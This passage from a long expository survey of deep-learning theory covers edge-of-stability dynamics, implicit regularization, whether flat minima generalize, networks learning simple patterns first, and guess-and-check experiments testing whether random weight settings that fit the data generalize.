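Standard theory does not predict the cycle because it treats the curvature as constant. Damian and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, gradient descent stays close to a method that lowers the loss while keeping the sharpness at or below 2/η. Their analysis covers a single unstable direction, but real networks often have several at once.

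Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, simplified the problem by averaging over the jumps. The average of *x* is zero, but the average of *x*² is not. If it is σ², the averaged weights follow

d*w*/d*t* = −η [∇*L*(*w*) + ½σ²∇*S*(*w*)]

where *L* is the training loss. This is gradient descent with infinitely small steps plus a penalty on sharpness, which the researchers call a central flow. Nobody has to choose the strength of the penalty. Once the sharpness reaches 2/η it stays there, and only one value of σ² keeps it constant:

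σ² = −2 (∇*S* · ∇*L*) / ‖∇*S*‖²

The penalty then cancels exactly the part of the movement that would raise the sharpness. In the two-dimensional valley, this would stop all progress along the floor, but a network has millions of other directions, and training continues along those that leave the sharpness unchanged.

The derivation is informal, but its predictions are precise enough to test. In a small image transformer, the central flow correctly predicted the average size of the jumps and stayed close to the actual weights, while the path with infinitely small steps drifted far from them. The general version handles any number of unstable directions. Another version covers RMSProp, a relative of Adam, and shows that its jumps steer it toward regions where it can take larger steps.

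The path of full-batch gradient descent is now fairly well understood, but nobody has explained why progressive sharpening happens or derived a central flow for training with random batches. The two-weight example is also an imperfect guide to neural networks. In *Understanding Edge-of-Stability Training Dynamics with a Minimalist Example* (2022), Zhu, Wang and colleagues point out that matrix factorizations often end well below the limit, as the example did at 12.8, whereas neural networks end just under it. They constructed a simple function that behaves more like a network. Theorists are still working on such models, for instance in *A Bifurcation Theory Framework for Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability* (2026).

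### Smaller steps, random batches and noisy labels

Finite steps also have an effect below the limit. Barrett and Dherin (2020), in *Implicit Gradient Regularization*, calculated it by asking which modified loss, followed with infinitely small steps, would lead to the same place as ordinary steps on the original loss. To first order in the step size, it is

modified loss = *L*(*w*) + (η/4) · ‖∇*L*(*w*)‖²

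A continuous path corrects its direction as the slope changes, while a finite step keeps going in its original direction, and the added term accounts for the difference. The term penalizes routes through steep regions of the loss but is zero at every minimum, so it can affect which minimum training reaches but cannot move the weights along a valley of perfect fits.

Step size can have only a small effect on sharpness. If the two-weight network starts at (3, 0), infinitely small steps lead to a minimum with a sharpness of 9.22, and steps of size 0.1 lead to one with a sharpness of 9.13. Cohen and Damian's group tested the modified loss on neural networks. Below the stability limit, it predicted the networks' paths slightly better than the original loss did, but it failed at the edge of stability, where finite steps matter most. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) uses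 the formula as a known answer for checking a method that infers hidden penalties from the training path.

*On the Origin of Implicit Regularization in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2021) extended the calculation to random batches. The penalty then applies to the squared slope of each batch's loss, so it also discourages weights at which the slopes differ between batches. *On the Implicit Bias of Adam* (2023) extended the calculation to Adam. The resulting term involves a different measure of the slope and, with typical settings, can work against reducing that measure.

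Once a network fits every example exactly, the slope is zero for every batch, so the noise disappears. Random errors in the labels prevent this. If we add a fresh random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the label in the two-weight example at every step, the error *e* never stays at zero and the imbalance keeps shrinking. It halves about every 6,000 steps when η is 0.1. The weights drift along the valley of perfect fits until they hover around (1, 1), the flattest point.

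Guy Blanc and others proved a more general version in 2019, and later work extended it. Label noise acts like a penalty on how sensitive the network's outputs are to its weights. This is some of the clearest evidence that noise can steer training toward flat minima. However, Cohen and Damian's group note that the existing analyses hold only in limiting cases, such as vanishing step size, and only when the loss is already near zero.

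### Whether flatness lowers test error

None of these results about the path of training implies better predictions. In the two-weight example, large steps and label noise both select a flatter minimum, but every perfect fit computes the same function, so this choice doesn't affect test error. In a larger network, different minima usually compute different functions, and whether the flatter ones predict better is an empirical question. In 2021, Cohen and colleagues wrote of sharpness, "We do not claim that this quantity has any connection to generalization."

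Some evidence favors a connection between flat minima and low test error. Barrett and Dherin found that stronger implicit regularization led to flatter minima with lower test error. In 2020 Pierre Foret and others introduced sharpness-aware minimization, which lowers the highest loss in a small neighborhood of the weights instead of the loss at a single point. It improved accuracy on several standard image datasets. This is better evidence than a correlation because the researchers intervened directly, but the method changes the whole course of training, not just the sharpness of the final weights.

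In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization* (2021), Jonas Geiping and others tested whether the noise is necessary. They trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 using the full training set for every update. Switching to full batches alone greatly reduced accuracy. When they also trained for longer, limited the size of the steps and added explicit regularization, the network matched one trained by stochastic gradient descent, with both above 95%. Random batches are not essential for good generalization on this task, which agrees with a much simpler full-batch experiment by Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro in 2014.

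But one of the added penalties was on the size of the gradient, and it was designed using the theory of what random batches do implicitly. The experiment shows that deliberate changes to training can replace the noise, but it also supports the view that the noise was useful.

Sharpness has done less well as a predictor. One form of it did well in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, but that covered only small convolutional networks. In *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023), Maksym Andriushchenko and others tested a wider range, including networks trained on ImageNet and language models adapted to new tasks. Their measures do not change when the weights are rescaled, so the objection by Dinh and colleagues did not apply.

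"A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization" (2023) found that sharpness did not correlate well with test error. Sharpness mostly tracked training settings such as the step size, which were associated with better generalization in some experiments and worse in others. In several cases, sharper networks made fewer errors on data drawn from a different distribution than the training data.

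A confounder of this kind could also explain the older results. Step size and batch size affect both sharpness and test error, so sharpness and test error can move together in one set of experiments and apart in another. A network can also move to a flatter region without changing any of its classifications. Cohen and colleagues observed in 2021 that under cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, sharpness typically falls at the end of training because the loss curves less as the network becomes more confident.

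## Training fits simple patterns first

Minimum norms, margins and flatness all describe the solution that training reaches. Another possible explanation of generalization is the order in which a network learns. If training fits simple patterns before complicated ones, a network may learn most of what is general in its data before it starts to memorize. Caruana and colleagues had seen a large network make predictions similar to those of smaller networks during training, and Arpit and colleagues had found that networks consistently learn some real examples before others.

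### Fast and slow directions in linear regression

Linear regression shows how such an order can arise. Suppose the loss is half the average squared error, and the inputs vary independently along several directions. Let λ be the average squared size of the inputs along one of them. The slope of the loss for that direction's weight is λ times *r*, the weight's distance from its best-fitting value. Each step of size η therefore multiplies *r* by 1 − ηλ, and with small steps

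*r*(*t*) = *r*(0) · exp(−ηλ*t*)

A direction with λ = 1 converges a hundred times as fast as one with λ = 0.01. With η = 0.1, the share of the distance that remains is:

| Steps | λ = 1 | λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 37% | 99% |
| 100 | 0.005% | 90% |
| 1,000 | practically 0 | 37% |
| 10,000 | practically 0 | 0.005% |

After 100 steps, training has fit the fast direction but barely fit the slow one. Stopping there can help when the labels are noisy. With noise variance σ² and *n* examples, fitting a direction completely adds about σ²/*n* to the error on new inputs and removes λ*w*² from it, where *w* is the true weight.

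Suppose σ² = 1, *n* = 100 and both true weights are 0.5. Fitting either direction adds 0.01 to the error. Fitting the fast direction also removes 0.25, but fitting the slow one removes only 0.0025, so it increases the error overall. Training to the end leaves an error of 0.020 beyond the unavoidable noise, while stopping after 100 steps leaves 0.012. But if the true weight in the slow direction were 5, stopping after 100 steps would leave an error of about 0.21. Early stopping works when the strong directions in the data carry most of the signal.

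In *Towards Understanding the Spectral Bias of Deep Learning* (2019), Cao, Fang and colleagues used the neural tangent kernel to prove a similar result for very wide networks. Training again splits into independent directions, each learned at its own speed. When the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere, smoother functions are easier to learn.

### Learning in steps

If the inputs vary equally in every direction, linear regression learns all the weights at the same speed. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, showed that a hidden layer changes this, even when its units are linear. They split the relationship between inputs and outputs into independent patterns, each with a strength *s*. The network's version of a pattern is a product *u* = *ab*, where *a* and *b* are the sizes of its weights in the two layers. The slope for each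 factor is proportional to the other factor, so if the two start equal,

d*u*/d*t* = 2η*u*(*s* − *u*)

Without the hidden layer, the right-hand side would be η(*s* − *u*). Because of the extra factor *u*, growth is slow and exponential at first, as in the diagonal network. The rate is 2η*s*, so strong patterns take off sooner. The full solution is

*u*(*t*) = *s* / [1 + (*s*/*u*₀ − 1) · exp(−2η*st*)]

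For a starting value *u*₀ of 0.001, with time in units of 1/η, it gives:

| Strength of the pattern | Time to learn 10% | Time to learn 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.76 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 1.35 | 2.45 |
| 1 | 2.35 | 4.55 |

The two-layer network learns each pattern almost completely before it makes much progress on the next, so the loss falls in steps with plateaus between them. Without the hidden layer, the network would learn 90% of every pattern by the same time, 2.30. Stopping the two-layer network's training between steps gives a low-rank matrix built from the strongest patterns.

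The derivation assumes starting weights that keep the patterns separate, but simulations from small random weights closely followed the predicted curves. A nonlinear network also followed them closely on a task with 32 items arranged in a tree of categories, though Saxe and colleagues warned that this match probably depends on the task.

*SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) describes similar steps in nonlinear networks with one hidden layer. Training time depends on how many new inputs the network has to discover at once. The product *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ is hard to learn alone because no single input helps predict it. The sum *x*₁ + *x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₁*x*₂*x*₃ is easier because learning each term helps the network learn the next. The general claim is a conjecture, proved for one class of functions under technical assumptions about training.

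### Linear classifiers first

In *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) tested whether ordinary networks learn in a particular order. They trained networks without regularization on four two-class tasks, such as telling the digits 0–4 from 5–9, or animals from objects in CIFAR-10. For each task they also found a good linear classifier and measured how much of the network's performance the classifier explained.

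Their measure uses mutual information. I(*F*; *Y*) is the amount by which knowing the network's answer *F* reduces uncertainty about the correct label *Y*. I(*F*; *Y* | *L*) is the further reduction for someone who already knows the linear classifier's answer *L*. The share that the linear classifier explains is

[I(*F*; *Y*) − I(*F*; *Y* | *L*)] / I(*F*; *Y*)

When the network first matched the linear classifier's performance, this share was between 74% and 80% on all four tasks. For a hypothetical classifier of equal accuracy that made its mistakes at random, it would have been between 2% and 52%. The network had therefore learned much the same rule as the linear classifier, not just one of similar accuracy. The network later performed much better than the linear classifier, but the information they shared stayed about level, even after the network had fitted every training example.

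Sometimes the linear stage covers only a small part of what a network learns. On the task of separating the first five classes of CIFAR-10 from the last five, the best linear classifier was right about 58% of the time, and an 18-layer residual network was right more than 90% of the time. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore also compared the large network with simpler convolutional networks of two, four and six layers. Each explained most of the large network's early performance and then leveled off in turn, but the stages overlapped more for the deeper models. The number of layers is a rough measure of complexity, and the researchers left open what the right measure is and why networks learn in this order.

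### Low frequencies first

Frequency is a more precise measure of simplicity. A low-frequency function changes gradually as its input changes, while a high-frequency one fluctuates rapidly. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer network to fit a sum of ten sine waves, with between 5 and 50 cycles over the range of inputs. They used all 200 data points at every step, so there was no batch noise. The network fitted the low-frequency waves first, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest.

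They then added a wave to the correct outputs for MNIST digits, as a kind of label noise. A low-frequency wave worsened the best validation loss, but a high-frequency wave hardly affected it, because the network learned to recognize the digits before it fitted the wave. With further training it fitted the wave too and the validation loss rose again, so learning the digits first helped only if training stopped early enough.

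Whether a function counts as low-frequency depends on the shape of the data. When Rahaman and colleagues placed the inputs along a flower-shaped curve, adding petals made rapid changes along the curve easier to learn. The distance from the flower's center, for example, changes gradually across the input space, but along a curve with 20 petals it rises and falls 20 times. A network can therefore produce rapid changes along the curve with a function that changes gradually across the input space.

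Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs (2021), in *Spectral Bias in Practice*, found the same preference for low frequencies in modern networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. But changes to training that raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 tended to produce functions that were smoother (lower in frequency) near examples of each class and higher in frequency overall.

### Averages before finer statistics

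Other researchers have asked which features of the data a network uses at each stage of training. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained four residual networks from the same starting weights, one on CIFAR-10 and the others on three artificial copies of it. The crudest copy matched only the average image of each class and the covariances between pixels. For about 50 steps, the network trained on this copy recognized real photographs as well as the network trained on real ones. The networks trained on the two more realistic copies, which were made with image generators, matched it for about 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

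Learning simple statistics of the data first is different from learning simple functions first. Refinetti and colleagues studied a single unit whose decision boundary was a straight line throughout training. The line's direction depended at first on the averages of the two classes, then on their covariances, and finally on finer details of the data.

In *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024) reversed the experiment by training on real images and testing on altered ones. They edited photographs of one class so that their averages and covariances matched those of another. After about 1,000 training steps, networks of one modern convolutional design labeled the edited images as the second class more than 40% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Later in training, the networks became much less sensitive to these edits.

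The same pattern appeared in language models. On random text that matched real text only in the frequencies of single words or word pairs, the models' loss first fell and then rose during training. In the larger models it later fell again, apparently because they had learned to infer a text's statistics from its earlier words.

This is compatible with the finding of Nakkiran and colleagues that networks retain what they learned early, because the two groups used different tests. Simple and complex rules mostly agree on ordinary photographs, so a network can keep giving the same answers as its early linear rule after it has come to depend on other features. The rules disagree on the edited images, so those images reveal the change in which features the network uses.

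### When simplicity hurts

A preference for simple features helps only if those features are the right ones. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which any one of several features was enough to determine the class. A classifier needed only one cutoff to use the simple feature, but several to use the complex features, because the classes alternated along them in five or seven bands.

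A network with 2,000 hidden units, trained on data with one simple feature and 249 complex ones, used only the simple one. Scrambling all the complex features did not affect how well it separated the classes, but scrambling the simple feature reduced it to guessing. Networks trained on images that stacked an MNIST digit on a CIFAR-10 photograph likewise relied entirely on the digit, although a network trained on the photographs alone was right about 95% of the time.

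The preference for simple features can also lower accuracy when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. In another dataset, the simple feature allowed at most 95% accuracy and each complex feature allowed 100%. The networks still relied on the simple feature, and their test accuracy was 94–95%, even after Shah and colleagues tuned the step size, batch size, momentum and weight decay. Their training accuracy was above 98%, so they seem to have memorized most of the training examples that the simple feature could not classify. The same networks reached 100% without the simple feature, so they could have learned a rule for these examples.

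These datasets were designed to make the effect extreme. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argues that simplicity bias can also hurt performance on some groups in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, if one group's examples are more complex for the model than another's.

How much simplicity is useful depends on the task. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) replaced max(0, ·) with activation functions that they optimized for performance on held-out data. On four standard image-classification datasets, this barely improved performance, and the optimization produced smooth variants of max(0, ·) that practitioners already use. When the same networks had to predict the class as a number, the new activation functions clearly helped, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions.

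The researchers also tested 16 collections of spreadsheet-style data, on which standard networks often do worse than decision trees. Adjusting the activation functions closed the gap. The best level of complexity varied across datasets, and for some a simple function was best.

Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, found a similar dependence in CLIP, a family of models trained on images and text. They measured simplicity bias as a model's sensitivity to coarse image features relative to fine ones. Models with a stronger bias did better on data from a different distribution, and models with a weaker bias resisted direct adversarial attacks better. The first result goes against what Shah and colleagues would predict, perhaps because they designed their datasets so that the simple features were unreliable.

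### After every example is fitted

The order of learning explains most when training stops early. In linear regression, it does not explain which solution training reaches when it fits the data perfectly. If one rescaled the steps so that every direction converged at the same speed, training from zero would still end at the minimum-norm solution, because the weights would still be a linear combination of the training inputs.

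In a nonlinear network, early training can affect which perfect fit to the training set the network eventually reaches. Nakkiran and colleagues compared two starting points for a small network, both with 88% accuracy on the training set. They produced one with 100 steps of ordinary training and the other by training on the same examples mixed with randomly labeled points. Further training from the second starting point fitted the training set but did not improve predictions on new data.

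They also proved that a simple linear model can fit all its training data and still keep the benefit of a good starting point. In their setup, one input agrees with the label except in a share *p* of cases, and each example has a noise input that almost no other example shares. If training starts close enough to the simple rule of predicting the label from the first input, the model fits every example, including the exceptions, and its accuracy on new data still approaches 1 − *p*. The weights on the noise inputs fit the exceptions, much as in benign overfitting.

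Real networks can lose some of their early gains as training continues. In experiments by Rahaman and colleagues, validation performance worsened as networks fitted high-frequency noise, and Arpit and colleagues saw the same with random labels. There is good evidence that networks learn simple patterns first, but much less evidence that later memorization is harmless. The damage may be small with clean labels, because there is less noise to memorize.

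Gradient descent may not be the only source of this order. Teney and colleagues cite work on untrained networks showing that architecture by itself can produce a preference for simple functions. If so, a network that fit its training data perfectly without gradient descent might also generalize.

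## Whether most weight settings that fit the data already generalize

In a procedure called guess and check, researchers draw all of a network's weights at random, repeating the draw until the network labels every training example correctly. The procedure adds no preference among the settings that fit, so if the resulting network generalizes, the cause must be the architecture and the distribution of the random weights. Under the volume hypothesis, it will generalize, because settings that generalize well occupy most of the volume of weight settings that fit the data. Gradient descent would then matter mainly because it is fast. Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro had claimed in 2014 that most settings that fit the data do not generalize well, but they did not measure this.

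### Exhaustive learning

In *Exhaustive Learning*, Schwartz, Samalam and colleagues (1990) studied networks small enough that they could check every weight setting. Each weight could take only two values, so a network with 20 weights has about a million settings. They computed how many settings still fit the data as the training set grew, and how accurate those settings were on average.

The whole learning curve follows from one distribution, which exists before any learning takes place. Let ρ(*g*) be the share of all weight settings that have accuracy *g*. A setting with accuracy *g* fits *m* random examples with probability *g*ᵐ, so the average accuracy of a random setting that fits is about

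G(*m*) = Σ *g*^(*m*+1) ρ(*g*) / Σ *g*ᵐ ρ(*g*)

where the sums run over all levels of accuracy. Suppose one setting in a million is always right. How soon a random fit becomes accurate depends on how good the other settings are:

| Examples | Accuracy of a random fit if the others are right 50% of the time | Accuracy if the others are right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 90% |
| 20 | 76% | 90% |
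| 30 | 99.95% | 90% |
| 100 | practically 100% | 90.4% |
| 150 | practically 100% | 98.8% |

In the first case, almost every setting is useless, but after 30 examples almost every setting that still fits is perfect. A large network can therefore have a vast number of settings that fit the data but generalize badly, without these being the majority of the settings that fit. The second case shows that settings that are nearly right are much harder to rule out than settings that guess at random.

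*Learning and Generalization in Layered Neural Networks* (1990), from Bell Labs, took a similar approach to functions. It explored all possible weights of a fixed network to find the probability of each input-output mapping the network can realize.

When weights can take any value, the settings that fit the data are measured by volume instead of counted. In *Weight Space Structure and Internal Representations* (1995), Monasson and Zecchina calculated these volumes for two kinds of network, each with *K* hidden threshold units that receive separate groups of inputs. The hidden units vote on the answer in a committee machine, while a parity machine's answer depends on whether an even or odd number of them are negative. A teacher network with the same architecture supplies the labels, and the student's weights are chosen at random from those that fit.

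A student parity machine with a large number *K* of hidden units does no better than guessing until it has about log₂ *K* examples per weight. Before that, the weights that fit the data form a huge number of separate regions, and the teacher's region is only one of them. After that, only the teacher's region remains, and the error drops to about 0.62 divided by the number of examples per weight. The committee machine's error falls smoothly, and is about twice that value while *K* is much larger than the number of examples per weight. With 1,000 hidden units and ten examples per weight, the committee machine is wrong about 12% of the time, while the parity machine is only near the point where it starts to do better than guessing. So whether most weight settings that fit the data generalize depends on the architecture, the target and the amount of data.

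### Random networks favor simple functions

These calculations assumed a teacher of the same kind as the student. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, asked which functions a network with random weights computes, without assuming a teacher. Their network had seven yes/no inputs, two hidden layers of 40 max(0, ·) units and one yes/no output. The inputs can be combined in 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They checked that the network could express almost all of them.

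They drew up to ten billion sets of weights and counted how often each function appeared. If all functions were equally likely, even ten billion draws would almost certainly never produce the same one twice. In fact some appeared constantly. A simple formula fitted the frequencies well, with the *r*th most common function having probability

P(*r*) = 1 / (*r* · ln 2¹²⁸) ≈ 1 / (89*r*)

The formula gives the most common function a probability of about 1%, and the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Whether the weights were Gaussian or uniform made very little difference.

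The common functions were simple. Writing a function's 128 outputs as a string of bits, the researchers measured its complexity with the Lempel–Ziv method, which counts new patterns much as a file compressor does. Every high-probability function had low complexity. Probability also correlated with the length of the shortest logical expression for the function. They had expected this from a bound in algorithmic information theory,

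P(*f*) ≤ 2^(−*a*K(*f*) + *b*)

where K(*f*) is the approximate complexity of the function *f*, and *a* and *b* depend on the network but not on *f*. The bound does not prove that a network has a bias, only that if some functions are much more probable than others, the probable ones must be simple. The counting experiment was needed to show that the bias exists.

A random network often computes a complex function, because there are so many complex functions that they are common together even though each is extremely rare. Under the fitted formula, every tenfold range of ranks has the same total probability, about 2.6%, so the million most common functions together account for only about 16%. The bias toward simple functions becomes useful when there are data to fit, because a given simple function that fits them is far more probable than a given complex one that does.

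Valle Pérez and colleagues turned this into a PAC-Bayes bound with the prior placed on functions instead of weights. Let P(*U*) be the probability that a random network fits all *m* training labels, which is the Bayesian evidence. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average error ε of random fits satisfies

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(*U*)) + ln(2*m*/δ)] / (*m* − 1)

With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the bound on the error is 8.9% if a random network has a 10⁻⁴⁰⁰ chance of fitting the labels. If the chance is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰, which is typical for random labels, the bound is 50%, no better than guessing. Using Gaussian processes to estimate P(*U*), the researchers obtained fairly tight bounds for MNIST and CIFAR-10 that rose and fell with the true error. But to apply them to trained networks, they had to assume that stochastic gradient descent samples the perfect fits "close to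 uniformly".

### How closely training matches random sampling

Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested that assumption in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020). They used two-class tasks and treated two networks as the same function if their labels matched on every image in a test set. For each task they trained between 10,000 and a million networks from different random weights, stopping each at the first pass with no training errors, and counted how often each function appeared. They then used the Gaussian process for the same architecture to estimate how often guess and check would produce each one.

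The two probabilities agreed closely for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks, on digits, pictures of clothing, film reviews and radar data. They also agreed for Adam and several other optimizers. Among functions that fit the training data, the Bayesian probabilities varied over hundreds of orders of magnitude, and training found functions from the tiny group with the highest probabilities, which were also accurate. Mingard and colleagues concluded that stochastic gradient descent is not the primary source of inductive bias. Batch size and the choice of optimizer made small but measurable differences, and changing the step size could offset the effect of batch size.

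This is strong evidence that training and random sampling favor many of the same functions, but weaker evidence about networks of ordinary width. The Gaussian process describes an infinitely wide network, and the researchers used wide layers to stay close to that limit. Training only the output layer of such a network is exactly equivalent to sampling from its posterior, so the two should agree to some extent.

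Mingard, Rees and colleagues tested the idea by changing the prior in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (2025). They moved networks between an ordered regime, in which signals from different inputs become more alike from layer to layer, and a chaotic one, in which small differences grow. On Boolean functions, the prior combined with an approximate likelihood accurately predicted which functions stochastic gradient descent would find. They describe the useful bias as one that exactly counteracts the increase in the number of functions as complexity grows. If there are 2ᵏ functions of complexity *k*, each must have a probability proportional to 2⁻ᵏ, which gives every level of complexity about the same total probability. The fitted formula in the 2018 experiment has a similar property.

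Gradient noise is another reason to expect a match. If the step size stays constant, stochastic gradient descent keeps bouncing around near a minimum. *Stochastic Gradient Descent as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2017) showed how to choose the algorithm's settings so that this motion approximates a Bayesian posterior. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017) compared the algorithm to Langevin dynamics, a process from physics that adds random noise to a downhill path. With the right amount of noise, Langevin dynamics visits each minimum in proportion to the evidence for it, so it spends more time in broad minima than in narrow ones. Gradient noise probably does not explain the match that Mingard and colleagues found, because they stopped training as soon as it reached zero error, which left the weights little time to move between minima.

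### The guess-and-check experiments

A direct test has to use finite-width networks and no gradients. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* took an early step in this direction by training a 13-layer image network with 11 gradient-based methods and two that were not gradient-based. The resulting networks all generalized far better than a linear model, which suggested that the choice of optimizer was not the main cause of good generalization.

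Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) then ran guess and check itself in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network with more than 10,000 weights, and drew each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. The tasks had two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10 images and between 2 and 32 training examples. The researchers found some weights that labeled every training example correctly and all 10,000 test images wrongly, so bad fits existed. Yet the networks found by guess and check generalized about as well as those trained by stochastic gradient descent, and much better than linear models.

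The researchers compared only networks with similar normalized losses. Scaling up the weights of a network that already fits the data makes its loss as small as one likes without changing any answer, so they normalized the weights before computing the loss. In slides for a talk on the work, *Loss landscape is all you need*, Chiang and colleagues acknowledged that stochastic gradient descent "would perform much much better" without this matching, because most networks found by guess and check had higher losses. They also tried larger training sets with gradient-free search methods, which change the weights a little at a time and keep improvements. The networks found this way also generalized about as well, but the researchers noted that this does not directly support the volume hypothesis, because such a search does not sample the fits at random.

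Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the experiment and found a problem with the starting weights. The scale of the weights doesn't affect guess and check in these networks, but it strongly affects gradient descent. Starting weights between −1 and 1 give very large outputs. Once an example is classified correctly, these outputs make its loss almost zero, so the gradient vanishes and training stops with many examples still close to the decision boundary.

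With 16 training images of the digits 0 and 7, they found:

| Method | Average test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess and check | 82.8% |
| Stochastic gradient descent, weights starting between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| Stochastic gradient descent, properly scaled starting weights | 96.3% |

The near tie had come from handicapping gradient descent. When Peleg and Hein started gradient descent from networks that guess and check had found, it made almost all of them more accurate on new images, though they already fitted every training example. The most accurate fits must therefore take up only a small part of the volume. But guess and check still did far better than the 50% expected by chance, using only 16 training images and no preference among fits. On this task, the architecture is enough for fairly good predictions, and gradient descent removes most of the remaining errors.

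The dispute also concerned width. Chiang and colleagues had reported that wider networks found by guess and check generalize better at the same normalized loss. Peleg and Hein objected to the normalization, which divides a network's output by the product of its layers' Frobenius norms (the square root of the sum of squared weights). A layer that passes 100 signals through unchanged has a Frobenius norm of 10, while one that passes four through has a norm of 2, although neither stretches its input. Normalized losses are therefore not directly comparable across widths. When they instead normalized by an estimate of how fast the output changes with the input, the trend reversed.

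They preferred to compare plain test accuracy, which needs no normalization. Across three architectures, stochastic gradient descent became more accurate as networks grew wider, while guess and check stayed about as accurate. The chance that a random network fits the training data also stayed the same. Extra width therefore did not make random fits worse, contrary to what classical theory would suggest, but it improved predictions only with gradient descent. The wider trained networks also had larger margins.

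With more layers, by contrast, guess and check did worse, and gradient descent either did worse or stayed level. Peleg and Hein attributed this to the architecture because both methods followed a similar trend. They also found that deeper random networks were less likely to fit the data, and took this as a sign that these networks compute more complex functions. But deeper networks may instead fit the data less often because they compute simpler functions. Deep random networks with max(0, ·) units can give nearly identical outputs for different inputs, and a network that puts every image in the same class cannot fit examples from two classes.

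### Why a small correct network has many larger equivalents

*How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias* (Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues, 2024) proved, without relying on a particular dataset, that randomly chosen weights that fit the training data generalize whenever a sufficiently small network could have produced the labels. Srebro, one of its co-authors, had co-written the opposite claim in 2014.

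The proof has two parts. The first is a version of the Occam bound. Let *p* be the probability that a random network computes exactly the same function as the small "teacher" network. Guess and check will draw such a network after about 1/*p* attempts on average, and it stops there if it has not already stopped. It therefore in effect chooses from a list of about 1/*p* rules that it could have drawn up before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the result has an error below ε if the number of examples *N* exceeds

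[ln(1/*p*) + 3 ln(2/δ)] / ε

The second part shows that *p* is larger than one might expect. Suppose each weight takes one of *Q* values, including zero, with equal probability. Take a network with one hidden layer, no biases and *d* inputs. A student with *H* hidden units computes the teacher's function under these conditions:

1. As many of its hidden units as the teacher has, say *h*, copy the teacher's incoming and outgoing weights. This fixes *dh* + *h* weights.
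2. The outgoing weight of each of the other *H* − *h* units is zero. This fixes *H* − *h* weights.
3. The incoming weights of those other units can be anything, because their signals go nowhere.

In total, only *dh* + *H* of the student's *dH* + *H* weights have to take particular values, so *p* is at least *Q*^(−(*dh* + *H*)). Suppose there are 100 inputs, the teacher has five hidden units, and each weight takes one of 16 values. For an error of 10% and 99% confidence:

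| Hidden units in the student | Weights in the student | Examples needed, using the equivalents | Examples needed, counting every weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,010 | 14,300 | 28,000 |
| 1,000 | 101,000 | 42,000 | 2.8 million |
| 100,000 | 10.1 million | 2.8 million | 280 million |

Under its assumptions, the theorem implies that with 1,000 hidden units and 50,000 examples, fewer than one in 10⁶⁰ of the perfect fits has an error above 10% on new data, for all but a negligible share of training sets.

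This bias toward small networks comes from redundancy. All weight settings are equally probable, but more of them compute a function that needs few units. The effect is weaker in deeper networks, because switching off a unit there requires setting its connections to every active unit in the next layer to zero. Giving each unit an adjustable scale, as in networks with batch normalization, strengthens the effect again, because setting that one number to zero switches off the unit. The number of examples needed then grows only in proportion to the student's width, rather than roughly with the geometric mean of the teacher's and student's sizes.

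Nobody knows how small a teacher for real data can be. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated the teacher sizes their theorem would require for ImageNet. For an 18-layer residual network with 30% error, the teacher could have one-eighth as many channels in each layer and about 241,000 weights. For a 50-layer network with 25% error, it could have one-twentieth as many channels in each layer and about 159,000 weights. These are still substantial networks, so the requirement is not absurd. But the researchers could not check whether such teachers exist, because training often fails to find good weights in small networks even when those weights exist.

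### When width defeats guess and check

The guarantee weakens as the student grows, and in some problems guess and check fails in wide networks. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Slutzky and colleagues (2025) proved this for matrix factorization. As the width of a random factorization grows, guess and check gets worse until it does no better than chance, whereas adding depth improves it.

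A small example shows why width does harm. Suppose we know three entries of a 2 × 2 matrix and want the fourth:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Row 2 | 3 | unknown |

If the network has a single linear hidden unit, the matrix has rank one, so the unknown entry must be 2 · 3/1 = 6. If the network has many hidden units with independent random weights, the four entries become independent Gaussian variables, as in Neal's limit. The three known entries then carry no information about the fourth, and guess and check fills it with a random number. Gradient descent from small starting weights still tends toward low rank at any width.

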